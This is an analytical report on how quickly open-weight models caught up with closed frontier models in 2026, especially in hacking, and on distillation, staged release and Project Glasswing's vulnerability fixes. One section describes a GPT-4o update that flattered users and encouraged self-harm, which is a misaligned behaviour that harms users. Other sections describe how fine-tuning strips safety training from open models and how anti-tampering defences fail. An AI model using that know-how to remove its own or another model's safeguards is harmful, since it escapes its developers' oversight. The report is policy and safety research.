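Closed rivals catch up faster. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports figures from Epoch AI researcher Jaeho Lee. GPT-4 held the top rating for about a year, but since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks. These figures are for models rather than companies, so some of the changes may be a company overtaking itself. A new leader also isn't necessarily better at everything the old one could do.

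### Newer figures

The UK government's AISI reported in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for models from January to September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), also tested the best of these models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

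Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a version of Epoch AI's index for hacking. The newest result is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new tests, it performed about as well as Mythos 5, which dates from June.

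| Ability and models compared | Source | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General, January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| General, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| General, GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 6 months |
| Hacking, January to September 2025 | AISI | 6–10 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | Barry | 6–7 months |
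| Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | About 5 months, to the release of weights |

These numbers don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's figure for the general lag grew slightly, while AISI's figure for the hacking lag shrank and then, in AISI's view, "broadly held". Four to seven months is a fair summary of the lag in 2026.

### Why the real lag may be longer

Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for well-known public benchmarks. The four-month average may therefore understate how far behind open-weight models are in unfamiliar or difficult work.

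The same pattern appears in hacking. Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and, according to an article in Lawfare, competed well with it on structured security tasks but was weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on short tasks, but only a nearly seven-month-old one on a simulated attack with many steps. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may slightly overstate the lags.

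A bigger problem is that Epoch AI can rate only models with enough public results. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got the comparable Fable 5. A developer four months behind the public frontier when Fable 5 launched would have been more than seven months behind what Anthropic's staff were using. But only people who knew about the internal model could use the extra time.

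### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer catch up faster. The answers can include worked solutions, code and long sequences of actions with software tools, which would cost far more to commission from human experts. Companies commonly distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

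In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with the model. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, whose campaign it detected before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic traced another campaign to Moonshot by matching request details to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning as well as its answers.

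*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a larger accusation, made in June. In a letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The alleged campaign ran from April 22 to June 5, averaging about 640,000 exchanges a day. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* (The Next Web) reports that Anthropic told US senators and White House officials the operators had links to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory.

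Outsiders can't easily check these attributions, because Anthropic holds the account records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and wants the government's help against them. Osmonbekov (2026) points out that existing US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation on this scale. Even if every figure is right, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the resulting models improved.

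Distillation also has limits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was so far behind American models at hacking, plausibly because the new model learns only from the older model's answers, and a model that refuses hacking requests gives few useful examples.

A developer can't distil a model this way if nobody outside the company can query it. During the alleged Alibaba campaign, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and Fable 5 launched four days after the campaign ended, so the fraudulent accounts presumably reached only weaker Claude models. Anthropic still argued that distillation would help China reach the level of Mythos Preview. That is possible, because good training data from a weaker model can save a developer months of work, but rivals would have had to find the remaining improvements themselves or steal them.

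### How long Mythos Preview was ahead

Mythos Preview is a good test case because independent evaluators gave later models the same tasks. The main task is The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network, and nobody is defending the network.

| Date in 2026 | Days after April 7 | Event |
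|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected partners |
| April 23 | 16 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public |
| June 16 | 70 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 with open weights |
| July 16 | 100 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3, with weights due by July 27 |
| About August 28 | About 143 | Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| November | 208–237 | Moonshot releases the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |

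No model had completed The Last Ones before Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 and did better on a range of shorter tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With only ten attempts each, a difference of one success is weak evidence that Mythos is better. Willison (2026) noted on April 30 that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. On this evidence, Anthropic's exclusive lead lasted 16 days from the announcement, or 58 days from the start of wide internal use.

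Anthropic then moved ahead again without announcing a new model. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5 had therefore matched the early April version of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic kept its lead at the higher level somewhat longer.

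The average lag would have poorly predicted when OpenAI caught up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking benchmarks. A rival that followed the trend would have reached the same level in about November, but OpenAI made a similar jump at almost the same time as Mythos Preview.

The ability was effectively released with GPT-5.5, but the two companies could still have withdrawn it if both had agreed to. Only an open-weight model at the same level would make that impossible, and evaluators disagree about when one appeared.

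GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average. In a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test on 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, whereas the best models did so for 20 vulnerabilities on average. It would therefore be misleading to date the end of Mythos Preview's lead from Kimi K3's one completion of The Last Ones.

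The case for GLM-5.3 is stronger. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities and that it beat Fable 5 on a benchmark of known security flaws. That comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's relative ability, because Fable 5's classifiers restrict hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, and concluded that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

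Barry's estimate doesn't quite fit that conclusion. Six to seven months before the release of GLM-5.3's weights was late January or February, before anyone outside Anthropic had Mythos Preview. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 can do the same kinds of things but less reliably. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a safer choice for the end date, because it matched Mythos 5, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview. Open-weight models therefore lacked the ability for about five to eight months after April 7.

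Anthropic had expected many other companies to develop such models within six to twelve months, according to SC Media UK. That was a reasonable forecast for wide availability, but it was little help in predicting when the first rival would appear. Frontier models have also become more capable since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off.

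### The adaptation buffer

In 2025 Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. She argues that keeping any given ability in a few hands becomes harder every year because models with that ability become cheaper to build. She would therefore put more effort into preparing for its spread. AISI similarly calls the gap between closed and open-weight models a "preparation time" for defenders.

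If a capability first appears on date $t_0$, defenders learn of it on date $t_n$ and it spreads widely on date $t_w$, then

$$\text{buffer}=t_w-t_0,\qquad \text{time to prepare}=t_w-t_n$$

The buffer for Mythos Preview was about 185 days if measured from February 24, when staff got the model, to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Most defenders heard about the model on April 7, so they had about 143 days to prepare. Anthropic's selected partners could use the model to look for flaws during that time, while everyone else had only the warning.

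"Wide spread" is hard to date exactly, because it depends on cost as well as access. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. An expensive capability reaches fewer attackers than a cheap one, so the buffer can run out sooner for a bank than for a small business that nobody would pay much to attack.

The main objection to relying on the buffer is that time helps only if someone is told and then acts. Even then, a fix doesn't protect users until it reaches them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, using $1,000 worth of computing. Users were still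 exposed even though Mozilla had already done much of the work the buffer is meant to allow.

By late October, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures had earned the nickname "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thinks the strain on security teams may be a sign that the system is working, since more people are now finding and fixing flaws. It is too early to tell how much damage the months of preparation prevented.

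A developer can give defenders a little more time by delaying a model's release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them under a permissive licence. Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws, but many organisations take longer to install an update. If a developer never announces an internal model, defenders may get no warning until another company releases one with the same capabilities.

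## What can outsiders do with a model once its weights are public?

Publishing a model's weights lets other people change the model as well as run it. They can adapt it to a language, a profession or a company's own data, or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The versions people are using a month after release may therefore differ a good deal from the one the developer tested beforehand.

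### Why fine-tuning is fast

Pretraining a frontier model takes weeks or months, but fine-tuning can take an afternoon. The pretrained model can already write, program and answer questions about biology. Fine-tuning mostly changes how the model uses these abilities, which takes far fewer examples than learning them did.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, made fine-tuning cheaper still with a technique called low-rank adaptation. A model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original matrix $W_0$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to the original:

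$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, so together they hold $r(d+k)$ numbers. The person doing the training chooses the rank $r$, which is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds 16 × 8,192 = 131,072, or about 0.8% as many.

Hu and colleagues guessed that this would work because the change a new task requires is much simpler than the model itself. In their tests, adapters did about as well as full fine-tuning, and sometimes better. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. It also shrank the file for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, though anyone using that file still needs the original model.

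In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on the last step, training a model to follow instructions. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) presented the result, a version of a small LLaMA model, on March 13, 17 days after Meta announced LLaMA. The researchers paid less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples. The training took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. In blind comparisons, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 won 89 times, although the judges were five of the researchers and Alpaca still made up facts.

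Stanford's Alpaca project took less than two months, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). Tatsunori Hashimoto, who worked on Alpaca, thought much of its performance came from LLaMA. Meta had already paid for LLaMA's pretraining, and OpenAI had paid to build the model that wrote Alpaca's training examples. The team later took down its public demonstration, partly because its content filters were inadequate, but it could not take back the training recipe and data it had already published.

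Outsiders have adapted later models about as quickly. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and the AI search company Perplexity had built R1 into its product by the end of the month. In February, Perplexity published a retrained version called R1-1776. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) lists R1-1776 among several "uncensored" models made by outsiders.

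| Original model | Later version | Who made it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 24, 2023 | Alpaca, March 13, 2023 | Stanford | 17 days |
| DeepSeek R1, January 20, 2025 | R1-1776, February 18, 2025 | Perplexity | 29 days |
| GLM-5.2, June 16, 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 14, 2026 | Z.ai itself | 59 days |

The last row shows a developer improving its own model, but it gives an idea of how much further training can add. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports from Z.ai's figures that the score on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. People who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore had much of what they needed to make a model far better at hacking, though they lacked Z.ai's data, training software and computers.

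### What becomes of the safeguards

People can cheaply remove the safeguards that developers train into open-weight models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 such models, five of which had special defences against tampering. Tampering could remove the safeguards from every model while preserving most of its general ability. Most of the models were small, and the tests measured willingness to answer harmful requests more than the danger of the answers. Even so, the special defences were meant to keep models refusing such requests, and they largely failed.

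Safety training usually comes late in a model's development and changes the model's behaviour much more than its knowledge. Later training can therefore undo it, sometimes by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless documents may weaken its refusals without noticing.

People have already made versions of thousands of open-weight text models with the safeguards deliberately disabled, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fewer people can modify the largest models, because running them still takes powerful hardware (GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen). However, one capable team can publish its altered version for everyone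 else.

### How OpenAI tested for the worst case

A developer that expects people to alter its model can try altering it first. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years. That January, Sam Altman had said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, as Willison recorded.

OpenAI planned to release its open-weight model in June, then postponed it. Altman attributed the delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing" (Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*). In July, days before a new launch date, he postponed it again, this time for more safety tests, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (full statement in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). OpenAI released the model on August 5, about three weeks after the planned July date.

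Before the release, OpenAI examined whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to what it calls "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

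Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI simulated a team of attackers with machine learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They applied OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods to a near-final checkpoint. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, gave another extra training in biology with a web browser, and trained a third on 264 hacking challenges.

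The extra training substantially improved the model's results in biology, mainly because the model stopped refusing requests and could use the web. On all but one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, it still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below High. It was also still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In outside tests with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1.

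Extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, and the company published the weights.

This was a much better test than checking whether the public version refuses bad requests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a fine-tuning test before release. The test could still have missed something, because the training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was basic, and Wallace and colleagues didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

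Comparing a model with those already available also has a weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If each new open model may be 5% more dangerous than the last, the danger can grow by 63% over ten releases, although no single increase seems large. A developer therefore also has to assess how dangerous the model is in absolute terms.

The reassuring result on hacking probably wouldn't hold for a newer model. In 2025, gpt-oss failed largely because it was poor at long tasks, but by August 2026 GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. A developer would have to repeat the exercise for each substantially better model.

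### Can safeguards survive fine-tuning?

A safeguard might last longer if the model never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some, they first removed documents on subjects related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

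O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (rounds of adjustments to the weights) on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the limit for those methods at several hundred steps when independent researchers attack them, although their inventors often report thousands.

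A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a document. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, helped prevent this, but no combination of safeguards held up when someone both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. Teaching models false information about biological threats didn't help much. Filtering seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

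Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $140 at a rental price of $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data would be a bigger obstacle than computing. The relatively harmless research dataset they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, including its tests, and a cost like that would deter an amateur much more than a government.

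The amount of data a developer removes also appears to matter. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Removing only part of the data on a subject probably leaves enough for a large model to learn it.

Work in 2026 has tried to make data filtering more precise and its effects more durable. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, which keeps more of the useful text. In their experiments on models of up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models.

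Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed medical documents from the training data. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they also adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. Afterwards they counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

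| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio rises quickly with model size, which is encouraging because most safeguards don't improve as models grow. But the largest model here is far smaller than frontier models, and the 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning equal only about 0.01% of its pretraining text. With more fine-tuning, the safeguard's advantage over token-level filtering disappeared on medical questions.

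Some developers of biological models already rely on filtering training data. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had established how well filtering resists tampering in biological models, and that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes can improve some of its risky abilities.

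Filtering is less suited to hacking, because a good programming model has to understand how software fails, whereas a general assistant can do without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. Unfortunately, hacking is the dangerous ability that open-weight models clearly acquired in 2026.

### Why the decision has to come before publication

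The developer of a hosted model can still act on what it learns after release. In April 2025, after outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, by Casper and colleagues' count. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, had said before the release that "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025)).

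A developer's time to decide whether to release a model's weights ends on the day it publishes them, even for uses that begin much later. If someone discovers a dangerous use a year after publication, the developer can warn people and help them prepare, but it can no longer withhold the model. It therefore has to find out anything it wants to know for that decision, including what others could turn the model into, before it publishes the weights.

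*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers judge a model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced outsider could make from it. By that standard, a capability that is tolerable behind a monitored service may be too dangerous in a model with public weights. The framework would allow full release if even the altered versions pose an acceptable risk, restrict access in doubtful cases, and suspend release if the model crosses a red line.

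The framework comes from Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and presents GLM-5.3 as a good example of a careful release. Z.ai developed GLM-5.3, so it is not a neutral judge. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying a delay to open weights on safety grounds. But Z.ai's two-week delay left little time to train worst-case versions of the model, test them and respond to what they can do.

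Now that GLM-5.3's weights are public, Z.ai can control their use only through its licence. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence permits fine-tuning and commercial use, and requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. The licence gives Z.ai some influence over large cloud companies but none over criminals.

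### Is open release worth the loss of control?

Open weights have large benefits, probably most clearly for research. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, repeat its experiments and study a model's internal workings, which they often can't do through a hosted service. Much of what researchers know about fragile safeguards comes from attacking open models. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so others could continue the work.

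Open weights also help competition. A small company can build on a strong model without paying for pretraining or depending on a rival's service. People can adapt models to languages and specialised jobs that large developers neglect. A hospital can run a model without sending patient data elsewhere. Tse and colleagues add that open release spreads influence over AI beyond a few rich companies and countries.

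For defence, the benefits depend more on timing. Security teams can run an open model on their own systems, adapt it and keep using it if a provider withdraws its service, but attackers get the model on the same day. Some defensive work doesn't require public weights. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3, before releasing the weights. Defenders could start fixing those flaws without the model.

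Most of the benefits to research and competition last for years, so a delay of a few weeks reduces them relatively little. The delay does more harm to defenders outside the group of selected partners, especially if attackers already have something similar. Holding back a model achieves very little if an equally capable open model already exists. The case for publishing is therefore strong for most models and weakest for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, where a developer also has the least experience to go on.

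### Fine-tuning without giving away the weights

A developer can offer some of the same flexibility through its own service. Customers upload examples, and the developer trains a modified copy and runs it for them. The developer can screen the examples, test the new version, monitor its use and delete it. Hossain and colleagues point out that many defences work only under this arrangement, because they require control over the fine-tuning or a chance to repair the model afterwards.

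Researchers have got harmful training past the screening. But the developer can shut down a bad copy and improve its checks, so it can still change its mind. Customers lose some independence because they have to share their data, accept the developer's rules and rely on it to keep the service running. Researchers still can't examine the weights.

A developer can also use such a service to rehearse an open release. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer would then want to leave fine-tuning largely unrestricted, so that it could see realistic misuse. It would learn what people make from the model while it could still decide not to release the weights.

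## What does releasing a model in stages achieve?

In a staged release, a developer starts with a few users or a weaker version of a model and widens access in steps, so that each step can provide evidence for deciding on the next.

Staged releases vary a lot in length. OpenAI released GPT-2 over nine months in 2019. In 2026, Anthropic took 63 days to go from announcing Claude Mythos Preview to offering the public a model of similar ability, and Google took 13 days with Gemini 4 Argon. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that no standard length exists and that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

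### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, which was impressive at the time, but OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, for fear that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation by email and social media spam. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI started calling its plan a "staged release" in May, when it revised its decision to withhold the full model.

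| Month in 2019 | Weights in the version published | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI wanted to study the smaller versions of GPT-2 before publishing the larger ones. It also wanted to give researchers time to work on countermeasures, and the public time to become more suspicious of what it read.

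OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to have little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had written code for a large campaign. This was useful evidence about amateurs and spammers but much weaker evidence about governments and skilled criminals, who don't usually plan in public, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged.

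Four research partners studied the versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI was still withholding. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the largest version.

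The delay worked only until someone else released a comparable model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model that month, partly to show it was possible. If the Brown model was about as good as the original, GPT-2's effective release came in August, three months before OpenAI published the largest version.

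By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI still kept to its schedule because it wanted to show the field an example of a complete staged release. That was a reasonable aim for an experiment in publishing, but withholding the last version no longer kept the capability from anyone with moderate skill.

### What makes a stage a real decision point

A company can widen access in stages without deciding anything, if each stage follows automatically from the one before. A stage is a real decision point only if the developer knows what it needs to learn from the stage and gets evidence on it before the next one begins. Someone must also be able and willing to block the next stage, and the developer must be able to withdraw what it has already released.

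GPT-2's release met some of these conditions. OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to publish the largest one. So OpenAI had a question to settle, although it never said how much misuse would be too much. It also had evidence, some of which bore directly on the decision. It could still withhold the largest version, but by November that would have achieved little. No stage could be reversed, because each one put weights on the internet.

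A stage can also end before the developer decides to end it. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, which left the company only that long to learn from the hosted stage before the weights were out.

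### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, six weeks after its staff started using it widely. About 50 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia among the partners. Many other organisations depend on these partners' software, so one fix can protect a very large number of people. Anthropic chose to impose the restriction, which its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require, according to a footnote in the model's system card.

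Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

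Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone may use and inspect open-source software, and volunteers often maintain it. Far fewer serious flaws, meaning those rated high or critical, were repaired than found.

| Open-source flaws, May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by a security firm or Anthropic | 1,752 |
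| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports describe flaws that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked to see the model's findings directly. Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws they knew about.

Anthropic gives three reasons. Security researchers conventionally allow up to 90 days before they publish a flaw, and most of that period had yet to pass. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably undercounted the patches. Maintainers were also overwhelmed, and several asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average.

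The first reason should have become less important over the following months. About five months after Glasswing began, VulnCheck, a security company, looked at Anthropic's public record. Anthropic then claimed 26,153 findings of all severities. Its record listed 202 as fixed and another 2,096 as reported to maintainers but not confirmed as fixed. The total includes many findings that nobody had checked, so comparing the 202 fixes with it would be unfair. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and not withdrawn, only about 9% were listed as fixed.

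### Did the fixes arrive in time?

The restricted period was supposed to let defenders fix software before others had a similar model, but OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale only 16 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Similar model | Known fixes to open-source software |
|---|---|---|
| April 23 | GPT-5.5 goes on general sale | No count for that date |
| May 22 | GPT-5.5 has been on sale for 29 days | 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, by Anthropic's count |
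| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with safeguards | 27 in Anthropic's public record |
| August to September | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | 202 in Anthropic's public record |

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the May count from an Anthropic web page. The count covers flaws of all severities and isn't comparable with the later rows. VulnCheck found that the detailed public record had listed only 27 fixes in the nearly three weeks since its launch. Anthropic was already claiming 97 fixes at launch, so outsiders could look up fewer than a third of the fixes it reported.

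Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, objected to this in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, but not of flaws that maintainers have already fixed and announced, so it could have made at least the count of those easy to check.

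None of these figures measures how many fixes had reached users. Many organisations install patches late, so fewer users must have been protected than one would expect from the number of patches.

The partners' own products probably did better. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times as many patches as usual into its latest release, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But Anthropic's May update gives no count of fixes for the partners' 10,000 flaws, so it's impossible to work out what share they had fixed when GPT-5.5 arrived.

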